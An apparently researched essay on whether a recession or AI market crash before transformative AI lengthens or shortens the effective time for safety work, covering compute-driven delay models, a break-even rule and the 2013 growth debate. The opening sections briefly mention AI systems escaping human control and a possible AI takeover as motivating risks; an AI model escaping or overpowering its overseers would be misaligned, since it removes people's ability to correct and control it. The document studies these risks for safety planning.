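# Does domestic economic turmoil before transformative AI lengthen or shorten the window for safety work?

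## What is the window for safety work, and what would change its length?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some researchers expect it within a few years and fear that it could cause a catastrophe, for instance if systems more capable than people escaped human control or helped someone build a biological weapon. Safety work is the technical research, testing, security, law and institution-building meant to prevent such a catastrophe. It takes time and money. A recession, a market crash or mass unemployment in a leading AI country would change how much of each is available, possibly increasing one while reducing the other. Writers have argued since 2013 over whether slower economic growth is good or bad for AI safety.

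The window is the calendar time left before transformative AI arrives. The effective window is the amount of useful safety work that gets done and adopted in that time. A slump can lengthen the window and still shrink the effective window. If transformative AI comes a year later but half the safety researchers have left for other jobs, the extra year may not make up for the loss.

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives a rough definition much like the one above, then a more detailed test that AI can pass in any of several ways. AI passes if it can do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. It also passes if it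 can do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or accounted for more than half of all wages, in 2016. Finally, it passes if a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives such a transition directly. None of these requires AI to match people at everything, so the window could close before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a person can. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* reports that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it, which is a good reason to keep the longer one in mind.

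### How close is it?

In late 2026, AI does a growing share of the research that produces the next AI. The most detailed evidence is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models), gave METR access to its internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and judged that AI's own research probably explained most of the speed-up. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR described much of it as open to several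 readings.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pointed out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But there are reasons to expect it to take longer. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, double the March figure but still less than half. Forecasts therefore differ. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists the researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, the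 podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, and many sceptics. The five-year window in the calculations below is therefore an illustration, and may well be too long.

Forecasters disagree about whether a shortage of compute, the computing power needed to train, test and run models, will hold back AI progress, and this affects how much a slump could slow it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards shorter timelines but still thought such a shortage plausible. He thinks a doubling of speed without a shortage rules out the strictest versions of that idea, but that a shortage could still slow progress somewhat later. If he is right, the pace of progress depends on money for chips and data centres, and a crash could reduce it. A crash would have much less effect if AI researchers can go on improving AI with the chips already in place.

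Companies might also lengthen the window on purpose. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic with the company's own data and an offer to work on shared measures. Such an agreement would lengthen the window even without a slump. A slump might make the agreement easier or harder to keep, depending on how badly the companies needed new products to sell.

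### Kinds of turmoil

Economic turmoil here means a recession, a financial crisis, a market crash, a surge in unemployment, or unrest that follows from one of these. These events affect AI and safety work in different ways, so an argument about one may not apply to another.

An AI market crash is a large, lasting fall in the value and funding of AI companies, and it can happen while the rest of the economy grows. Developers that spend more than they earn would have to raise money on worse terms or buy less compute, so the argument that turmoil would delay transformative AI is strongest for a crash like this. Governments would keep most of their tax revenue and could still fund regulators and public research, but safety teams inside AI companies would be more exposed to cuts.

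A general recession could have nearly the opposite effect. Safety funding shrinks as tax receipts and donations fall, while investment in AI may hold up if its backers look past the slump, or if employers cut costs by buying AI instead of hiring. A recession that doesn't reduce AI investment is close to the worst case for the effective window, because transformative AI arrives no later and less safety work is funded before then.

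A banking crisis can slow AI development by restricting credit. Frightened lenders turn away sound borrowers along with weak ones, so a half-built data centre that depends on loans can stall even when customers are waiting for it. But governments also respond quickly to such crises with loans and guarantees, which could cancel the delay if they reached the AI companies.

Unemployment caused by AI itself is different because it is a sign that the technology works. The companies selling it are probably earning more, so the layoffs don't reduce their funding. By the time job losses are very large, AI may also be close to passing Karnofsky's test about jobs, which would leave little of the window to lengthen. Any delay would have to come through politics. Unrest would also act mostly through politics, although riots or sabotage might close a data centre directly. Politicians facing angry crowds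 may turn against AI, or they may be too distracted to deal with it.

These can run together, of course. An AI market crash becomes a general recession if enough households and banks have their money in AI.

### A crash as a cause and as evidence

If AI shares collapse, forecasters might push back their estimates for transformative AI by several years for either of two reasons. The crash may delay AI because developers can no longer pay for the compute they had planned to use. Or the crash may have happened because AI products disappointed, which would be evidence that transformative AI was already further off than investors had thought. The crash lengthens the window for safety work only in the first case.

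Suppose forecasters expect transformative AI in five years. Weak sales then persuade them that eight was always the better estimate, and the loss of funding pushes the date back to nine. The crash has caused only one year of delay, since the other three years correct the original forecast. Attributing all four to the crash would greatly overstate how much the slump helps safety work, especially because the slump also cuts safety budgets, however much delay it causes.

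How much evidence a crash provides about AI progress depends on its cause. Higher interest rates, a war that interrupts the chip supply or the failure of one indebted company could each lower share prices for reasons unrelated to what the models can do. Competition could also leave AI companies unprofitable while their systems kept improving. Anyone who treats a fall in prices as a sign that transformative AI is far away must also treat the preceding boom as a sign that it was near. Direct measurements of capability seem a better guide than share prices at present, particularly because developers have stronger internal models than the ones the public can use, a point Mowshowitz stresses in discussing METR's findings. Investors who see only the public models are basing their valuations on outdated technology.

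### A break-even rule

A simple account shows what a slump has to do in order to help. Count safety work in units, with one unit equal to a year's work at the present level of effort. A window of W years then holds W units. Now let a slump delay transformative AI by D years and cut safety effort by a fraction c for k years, after which effort returns to its old level. The delay adds D units and the cut removes c × k of them, so the effective window becomes:

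W + D − (c × k)

The slump enlarges the effective window only if D is greater than c × k.

Suppose the window is five years, the slump delays transformative AI by one year, and safety effort is cut for three years. A 30% cut removes 0.9 units of safety work and leaves 5.1, slightly more than the 5 that the field would have had without the slump. A 40% cut removes 1.2 units and leaves 4.8. The break-even point is a cut of one third. If the delay were only six months, the break-even cut over the same three years would be about 17%, so the result depends heavily on how long a fall in investment delays AI. The delay, D, can also be negative. A government that responded to a crash by spending heavily on AI might bring transformative AI forward, which would shrink the effective window unless safety effort rose.

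The rule holds regardless of the window's length only if the funding cut ends before transformative AI arrives. If the window is one year instead of five, a one-year delay doubles it, the 40% cut covers both years, and the field completes 1.2 units of work instead of 1. The same slump reduced the work completed in the five-year window but increases it here, because part of the cut falls after transformative AI arrives. However, a crash would probably not delay AI by a full year with only a year to go, since developers would already have most of the chips they needed.

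The assumption of constant effort matters more. If safety effort would otherwise grow by 20% a year, the year that the delay adds at the end contains much more effort than each of the years affected by the cut. The five-year window then holds about 7.4 units, and the slump with the 40% cut raises the total to about 8.5. But this assumes that underlying growth continues during the cut. If the slump also stops growth for three years, leaving the field no larger than it was before, the total is about 5.4. Losing recruitment and training would therefore do the most damage. Ord made a related point in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), guessing that an hour spent early on bringing people into the field could produce a hundred hours of work later.

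The rule also wrongly treats units as interchangeable. Some research has to happen in sequence because each project depends on the result of the one before, which Ord calls serial depth. For this kind of work, an extra year is worth more than extra staff, so a smaller field with more time may get further than the rule implies, provided that the cut does not break up teams partway through a sequence of projects. Ord was less sure of this point than of his others, and noted that examples from business imply lead times of a couple of years at most.

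Work near the end may be worth more, because researchers can then study the systems that matter. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes moderate progress on safety until AGI exists and a "safety windfall" afterwards, with some weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. A delay before AGI does not become more valuable on this view, because it adds another ordinary year of work on weaker systems. The result depends on when the cut to safety work happens. If the last year of the five-year window has three times the weight of each other year, the window holds 7 units, and a one-year delay raises the total to 8 before any cut. A 30% cut in the first three years reduces that to 7.1, still a small gain over the original 7, while the same cut in the final three years reduces it to 6.5.

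In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ajeya Cotra estimated that the last part of the window, from the automation of AI research to uncontrollably powerful AI, might last a year or less. The frontier developers plan to use AI for much of the safety work in that period, but none had committed to using a specific share of its AI labour this way. Competition might tempt them to use nearly all of it to make AI more capable, and a company short of money would be more tempted.

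Finally, safety work helps only if developers use the techniques and legislatures pass the proposed laws, so the total amount of work must be multiplied by the share that is adopted. In the example with the 30% cut, the slump raised the total from 5 units to 5.1, a 2% gain. If hard-pressed companies adopted even 2% less of what safety researchers produced, they would erase that gain. But a crisis that frightened legislators into requiring safety measures could outweigh a much deeper cut in research.

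## Is slower economic growth good or bad for AI safety in principle?

In June 2013, while rich countries were still recovering from the financial crisis, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that slow growth was probably good news. Yudkowsky was one of the first people to work on AI safety, and *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) drew 175 comments, including many of the objections below. (FAI is "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that reliably acts on good goals.)

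Yudkowsky saw the future as a race between research that would produce powerful AI of any sort and research that would show how to make it safe. He thought safety research would most likely lose because of its serial depth, the need to work in sequence that Ord later described. In particular, someone would have to work out how an AI could rewrite itself many times and still keep its original goals, and hiring more mathematicians would do little to speed that up. Capability research can proceed in parallel, since people can cobble an AI together from pieces that different teams have built, and it gains more from raw computing power. A richer world has more researchers and more computers, so growth speeds up capability research more than safety research. He said he would prefer a world where unsafe AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035.

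He asked whether a good person should turn down chances to help the economy grow. He did not suggest sabotaging it, which he thought would be risky and ineffective.

The computer engineer Wei Dai gave an example with invented numbers, in which unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, while people do 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. With no growth, unsafe AI arrives in 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. In either case, only 100 units of safety work are done by then, a twentieth of what is needed. Slower growth therefore adds no safety work before unsafe AI arrives, but Dai preferred it because it leaves 65 more years in which the ratio between the two efforts might change.

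So a slowdown that affects everything equally lengthens the window but leaves the effective window unchanged. Whether slow growth helps depends on what doesn't slow down with the economy. Besides serial thinking, Yudkowsky pointed to the movement of people worried about AI, which he believed was growing faster than the economy. Another commenter thought this was the best argument for his side, but noted that the movement's growth probably also depends partly on the economy.

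### Christiano and Grace disagree

Paul Christiano also began from the idea that speeding everything up is neutral, but reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that growth speeds up most of what people do on purpose, including science, education and attempts to improve government. It doesn't speed up ageing or natural disasters, and it speeds up wars and accidents less than everything else. A faster-growing world therefore has fewer wars before it reaches any given technology. As long as people are mostly trying to do good things, growth should help.

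He also thought that Yudkowsky's effect was tiny. For it to be the main consequence of growth, he wrote, five things would have to be true:

- The future depends mainly on whether AI is safe.
- Advanced AI is coming quite soon, and relevant work has already begun.
- Safety depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI keeps its goals stable.
- The main obstacle to that theory is serial depth.
- A 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how parallel the research is.

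Christiano could not see how anyone could give any of these five more than a 50% chance, and he put the chance that all five were true at less than 1%. Five 50% chances multiply to about 3%, so he must have thought some of them were much less likely than 50%. He guessed that even if all five were true, a sustained 1% rise in productivity would make the future only about 0.1% worse.

Yudkowsky replied that any event looks improbable if you split it into enough required conditions. A sceptic could have "shown" that a moon landing was impossible by multiplying the probabilities of a dozen requirements, some of them unnecessary, and ignoring other ways of getting there. He dismissed the premise about timing, merged the two about theory, and gave odds of at least 5 to 1, 2 to 1 and 10 to 1 for the remaining premises. At their lowest, those odds give a joint probability of about 50%. Christiano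 was not persuaded, and answered that a detailed causal story really is less likely than its negation because the negation can come true in so many ways.

Yudkowsky and Christiano were partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky was asking whether the effect was good or bad, however small. Christiano accepted that it could decide the matter if there were no other effects, but he thought the benefit of a lower risk of war was several orders of magnitude larger. That seems the better reply, since it doesn't depend on how anyone counts the premises.

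Some of the premises also look different in 2026. Christiano doubted that a boost to the economy in 2013 could matter much, because most of the relevant AI work probably lay far in the future. AI now does part of the research on its successors, so a large share of that work is happening today. But Yudkowsky's picture of safety research as mathematics that needs few computers no longer fits. As Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety research now competes with capability research and paying customers for the same chips. A shortage of compute would therefore slow safety research as well as capability research.

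Katja Grace accepted that safety work might be more serial than capability work, but argued that this favors faster growth, contrary to Yudkowsky's view. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel, and get further before retiring and being replaced by a beginner. She compared growth to slowing time down, since self-driving cars and better coffee lids leave people more time to think. Her argument applies to growth that makes researchers more productive without drawing many more of them into AI. It applies less well to an AI boom, which attracts people and money to capability research in particular.

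Other commenters doubted that safety work was unusually serial. One suspected that people tend to see their own field as serial and other people's as easy to divide up. Another thought progress in computer chips was more serial than safety research, because the chip industry already had so much money that more would add little, whereas safety research was severely short of money. On that view, extra wealth would help safety more than chip progress.

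### Bostrom's two kinds of risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a lever that could speed up or slow down technology as a whole. Which way to pull it depends on the kind of risk people face. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* distinguishes two kinds. A state risk comes from remaining in a situation, such as the risk of an asteroid hitting the Earth, which grows the longer people go without a defence. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, and it doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. State risks are therefore a reason to speed up, while step risks favour whichever speed leaves people better prepared.

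Bostrom treated AI mainly as a step risk and thought the state risks of the world before AI were low by comparison. On that view, a decade's delay would add little danger and could leave people better prepared. He was also wary of rapid progress in hardware. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's notes on his book, he thought abundant computing power would let developers build powerful AI by brute force, with less understanding of how it worked, and would help small projects that might care less about safety.

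The notes include an objection from Kenzi Amodei, who thought Bostrom might have underrated the state risks. Astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, so something may usually prevent civilisations from spreading through space. This obstacle is probably not runaway AI, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread would be as visible as they would have been. If the obstacle is still ahead of us, a different catastrophe may happen before one caused by AI, and waiting is riskier than Bostrom supposed. But the obstacle may equally be in our distant past, for instance at the origin of life.

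AI has since become a state risk as well, because powerful models are already in use. In Gan's model, slowing down spreads the same gains in capability over more months, which adds to the danger from models in operation and leaves the danger from each advance unchanged. The extra time helps only if safety research uses it to reduce the danger. In one scenario, with numbers based on a forecasting group's judgements, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous to meet a fixed limit on monthly risk. That takes at least 17 months, even with all of a developer's compute devoted to safety. A plan that does the safety research first and then follows the normal path of development leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. But this plan assumes that the developer's compute keeps growing throughout the delay and that all of it goes to safety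 at first. A slump would delay development without that growth in compute, and nobody would have committed to spending the time on safety.

### Growth that pays for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell have developed the most detailed argument for growth. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner warned that even a short period of stagnation could greatly reduce humanity's prospects. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents the fuller model, which starts from the hazard rate, the probability per year of a human-caused catastrophe that ends civilisation for good. Cumulative risk, X, is the sum of the hazard over all future years, and the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is e^(−X).

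Suppose first that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. If h(A) is the hazard at that level and s(A) is the speed of progress through it, then:

X = ∫ h(A) / s(A) dA

Speed appears only in the denominator, so doubling the speed through a dangerous stretch halves the time spent there and therefore the risk. If progress stops for good at any level with some hazard, X grows without limit and catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

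This part of the model gives no reason to expect later technology to be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner accepts new risks. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and the future they stand to lose is worth more, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve and have also proposed for pollution. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough with wealth, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that it does.

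In their simulation, today's hazard is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. A sudden jump ten years ahead raises that chance by roughly 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a year of stagnation would lower it by less than 0.1 points, so Aschenbrenner's early warning about short stagnation looks overstated. If an extra year of preparation cut the danger from AI by half a percentage point, that benefit would easily outweigh the loss.

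The main assumption is that the planner makes the best possible trade between consumption and safety, which real governments don't seem to do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that current policy is far from optimal even for people with ordinary concern for the future. In a 2019 discussion of the early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman had raised the related problem that countries that fear conquest will build dangerous weapons however rich they are, so wealth alone may not make them careful.

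Timing is also a problem, because the hazard in the simulation does not begin to fall until about 25 years from now. If transformative AI arrives in five years, people will not yet be rich enough to want the strict safety measures that the model predicts. A comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that the argument fails if the peak of the curve is high enough, and gives AI as the likely example. This is a serious worry if AI is mainly a step risk, because passing the peak faster would not lower it.

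Trammell and Aschenbrenner do consider step risks, which they call transition risks. In their model, the hazard depends on the speed of progress raised to some power. If the power is 1, each new technology carries a fixed danger, and how quickly the technologies arrive makes no difference unless policy changes. If the power is above 1, faster progress is more dangerous. Yudkowsky in effect believes the power is above 1 for AI, because a hurried transition leaves out the slow part of the safety work. Even then, a planner who responds well can make faster growth safer, but only up to a point. Nobody knows what the power is. The 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper concludes that the lowest-risk growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

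### Tolerance and rivalry

Policy may also be worse when the economy stagnates. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argued that rising living standards make societies more tolerant, generous and committed to democracy. People judge their living standards against their own past and against those of the people around them. When most people are better off than they used to be, they worry less about their rank, so they find it easier to accept immigrants or support help for the poor. When incomes stall, they become more protective of their status. Friedman drew much of his evidence from American history, where he linked long periods of stagnation to hostility towards immigrants and minorities. He treated the Great Depression as an exception because it led to the New Deal.

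Replies to Yudkowsky raised the same concern about AI, which Friedman was not writing about. Eli Tyre, commenting some years later, wanted advanced AI to arrive in a society with high trust and little scarcity, and feared that slow enough growth would make people bitter and cutthroat. Another commenter expected voters in a slump to take more technological risks, hoping to restore growth, and pay less attention to anyone urging caution. If these commenters are right, people in a slow-growing world might have more years to prepare but use them badly.

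The cause of the slowdown matters too. One commenter observed that a cold war between the United States and China would reduce growth while speeding up research with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost anything could outweigh the effect of growth on it. Another reply preferred high growth and total peace to the reverse, because a company is more likely than a country at war to be satisfied with a limited AI.

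### A growth rate and a crisis

Nearly all of these arguments concern growth that stays higher or lower for decades. Yudkowsky compared worlds growing at 4% and 1% a year. After twenty years, the first would be about 80% richer. A recession might reduce output by a few per cent for a few years, which is too little to change how much a society values safety in the way that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe. Friedman's effect would also require the slump to become a long stagnation.

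However, a crisis can change the balance between capability and safety work much faster than a growth rate does. In Dai's example without growth, the safety field completes 100 units of work before unsafe AI arrives. Slowing both kinds of work equally would leave that total unchanged. A crash that permanently halved only capability work would raise it to 200, while one that halved only safety work would lower it to 50.

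In the Trammell and Aschenbrenner model, a lasting acceleration reduces the risk from existing technology, whereas a temporary shock can raise or lower it. The planner's income in the model rises and falls with technology, but in a recession people get poorer without losing the knowledge of how to train AI systems. If the planner has already begun paying for safety, the model's logic implies that a recession raises the hazard, because safety spending falls while the dangerous technology remains.

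A crisis can also interrupt the long sequences of research that Yudkowsky wanted to protect. If it stopped both safety and capability research for two years, and both then resumed where they had left off, AI would arrive two years later and no safer. For the delay to help, safety researchers must keep working while capability research loses funding for long enough to postpone AI.

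## How much would a fall in investment delay AI capabilities?

A loss of funding delays AI only if it deprives AI research of something it needs, which would mainly be compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a report by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, found that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has roughly tripled each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this money comes largely from investors who expect future profits, and less from current revenue. A crash could therefore cut compute budgets even if the companies kept all their customers.

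Developers use compute to run finished models for customers, test new methods in experiments, and train the models they will release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of released models, and that experiments used the rest. A company whose compute stopped growing could protect its next big training run by cutting experiments. The next model would then arrive on time, but later models would be worse because they would lack the improvements those experiments would have produced.

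If sales collapsed, a company could also move idle chips from serving customers to running research experiments, which would reduce the delay. If it needed revenue to survive, it might instead move chips from research to serving customers.

### Spending can fall while compute grows

Chips last for years, so research depends on a developer's total stock more than on its purchases in any one year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, grows about 3.3-fold a year. A developer that has grown at this rate and now has 100 units of compute bought about 70 of them in the past year. To stay on trend, it must buy 230 more in the next year. If it buys only 70 again, it will have 170 units, and if it halves its purchases to 35, it will have 135. Chip orders can therefore fall sharply while a developer's total compute keeps growing,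 though 35% growth is far below the usual 230%.

These are units of computing power, not dollars. Chips get better each year, so a developer could spend somewhat less and still buy 70 units. Prices might drop further if failing rivals sold their chips.

A crash today might not slow the growth of compute for a year or two, because developers have already committed much of their coming spending and most data centres under construction will still open.

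### Why compute might set the pace

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how long AI capabilities would be delayed if compute grew more slowly. It measures capability by time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR had found that the time horizon at a 50% success rate on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew exponentially over those years, so the trend in time horizon might change if compute growth slows.

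Their model starts with training compute, C, and a multiplier, A, for the quality of the algorithms. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C, so the time horizon depends on the product A × C, called effective compute. The growth of A is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that give the same capability with less compute.

Better algorithms come from experiments. If E is the compute used for experiments, A improves at a speed of:

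dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate stays steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If developers stop adding experimental compute, algorithmic progress eventually fades as well. Without this step, the delays in the forecast would be much smaller.

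Suppose next that a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%, and that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute. Then:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Both growth rates were roughly constant from 2019 to 2025, so the multiplier that connects them must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. (Growth rates here are logarithmic. Half of 3.3-fold growth a year is 1.8-fold, because two years at 1.8 multiply to about 3.3.)

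The equations don't include researchers' labour, so Whitfill and colleagues also tested the effect of adding human researchers, using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff grew 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Human labour therefore makes little difference to the result, though AI labour might make a large difference.

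### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested the model's assumption that γ is constant, using two families of downloadable language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

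They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, which gave 30 data points, and fitted a single slope to all of them. After they allowed for different starting levels, this slope accounted for about 91% of the variation (R-squared 0.906). The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The points flatten somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that the largest Llama model trained on the same text as the smallest, which uses compute inefficiently. Correcting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949. If some of the flattening is real, each further gain takes more compute than the last, so a slowdown causes a longer delay. In a version of the forecast that includes the flattening, the date when AI can do week-long tasks slips by seven years instead of two.

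Two families of models are not much evidence, as the paper acknowledges. The test also measures only the effect of compute while algorithms stay the same, so it can't show that algorithms stop improving when compute stops growing. That assumption is more doubtful, and it matters most after a crash.

### 2033 instead of 2029?

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, reported by *The Information* in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2029 on the old trend, but in 2033 with the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress towards them happens before growth slows.

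The four-year delay assumes that growth slows and never recovers, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of a two-year slump. The dates also look too late now. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives updated METR figures showing that the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023. Progress that takes three to four years at seven months per doubling takes about two to two and a half years at the faster rate. AI would then reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in late 2027 or early 2028 instead of 2029. The slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins around the same time, so it would hardly delay this milestone.

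AI that can reliably complete month-long tasks is further off. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take more than eight doublings, or about three years at the faster rate. A slump that slowed compute growth in 2027 and 2028 would come in the middle of that period.

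The faster trend also casts doubt on the model's assumption that the multiplier is constant. A time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows about 50% faster than one that doubles every 196. Unless compute growth has sped up by as much, the multiplier has risen, and something other than compute has begun to drive AI progress. However, the measurements are becoming less certain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

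### From a slump to a delay

Suppose the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, and a slump reduces the growth rate of compute by a fraction f for n years. If compute then grows at its old rate from the lower level, AI reaches later milestones f × n years late. For example, if growth halves for two years, compute grows only as much as it normally would in one year, so the delay is one year.

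Milestones expected soon after the stop would be delayed less than later ones, because developers could keep improving algorithms for some time with the chips they already had. Those improvements would gradually slow, so the full delay would build up only later.

The delay is also shorter if compute grows faster after the downturn than it did before. Suppose a milestone is five years away, compute stops growing for two years, and it then grows one and a half times as fast as before. After the pause, the five years' worth of growth takes three years and four months, so the milestone arrives four months late. A milestone three years away would arrive a year late, because developers would have less time to catch up.

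The same rule can be applied to the developer with 100 units of compute, assuming that none of its chips wear out:

| Yearly purchases for two years | Compute after two years | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rising on trend | 1,089 units | None |
| Flat at 70 units | 240 units | 15 months |
| Halved to 35 units | 170 units | 19 months |
| None | 100 units | 24 months |

In this model, flat purchases cause more than half the delay that a complete stop would. AI could therefore be delayed by more than a year without a crash, if purchases merely stopped growing. The depth of a crash matters less than how long purchases take to start rising again.

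### Do better algorithms need more compute?

All of these delay estimates rest on the assumption that algorithmic progress depends on growth in compute. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders had usually overestimated how many it used. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who also thought that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research came from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it.

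Data from OpenAI may support the same conclusion. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for its models' error in predicting text after their first stage of training. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. But a plot of error against release date doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

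If algorithms kept improving at the same rate without more compute, a freeze in compute growth would stop only part of AI progress. Tadepalli uses an estimate, based on work by Whitfill and colleagues, that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in the time horizon. A two-year freeze would then stop only the other 54%, delaying capabilities by about 13 months instead of 24.

Kaplan's figures do not show that algorithms would improve like this, though, and he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A model that took little compute to train may still have required a huge stock of chips, because its developer may have used a great deal of compute on the experiments that made such efficient training possible.

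Outsiders don't know how fast algorithms are improving or why. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold improvement a year, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 37.

Some improvements also work only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If many techniques are like this, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would eventually run out of improvements they could use. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing once they have outgrown the available training compute, so freezing compute eventually stops progress.

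Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for rapid progress without new chips, but expects the effect to be small. He guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so their measurements should mostly capture gains they could have made on the chips they already had. If he is right, a freeze of a year or two would slow progress only slightly through this effect, though a longer one might slow it more.

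Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of public methods and datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used about a ten-millionth of the compute in a run of 10^26 operations, so the proportions may differ at the frontier. In a crash, companies would keep their existing datasets but have less money for new ones, especially if experts had to write them.

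### Could AI researchers make up for missing chips?

AI systems might do research well enough to keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen. If such an explosion began before a crash, the loss of new chips would matter much less.

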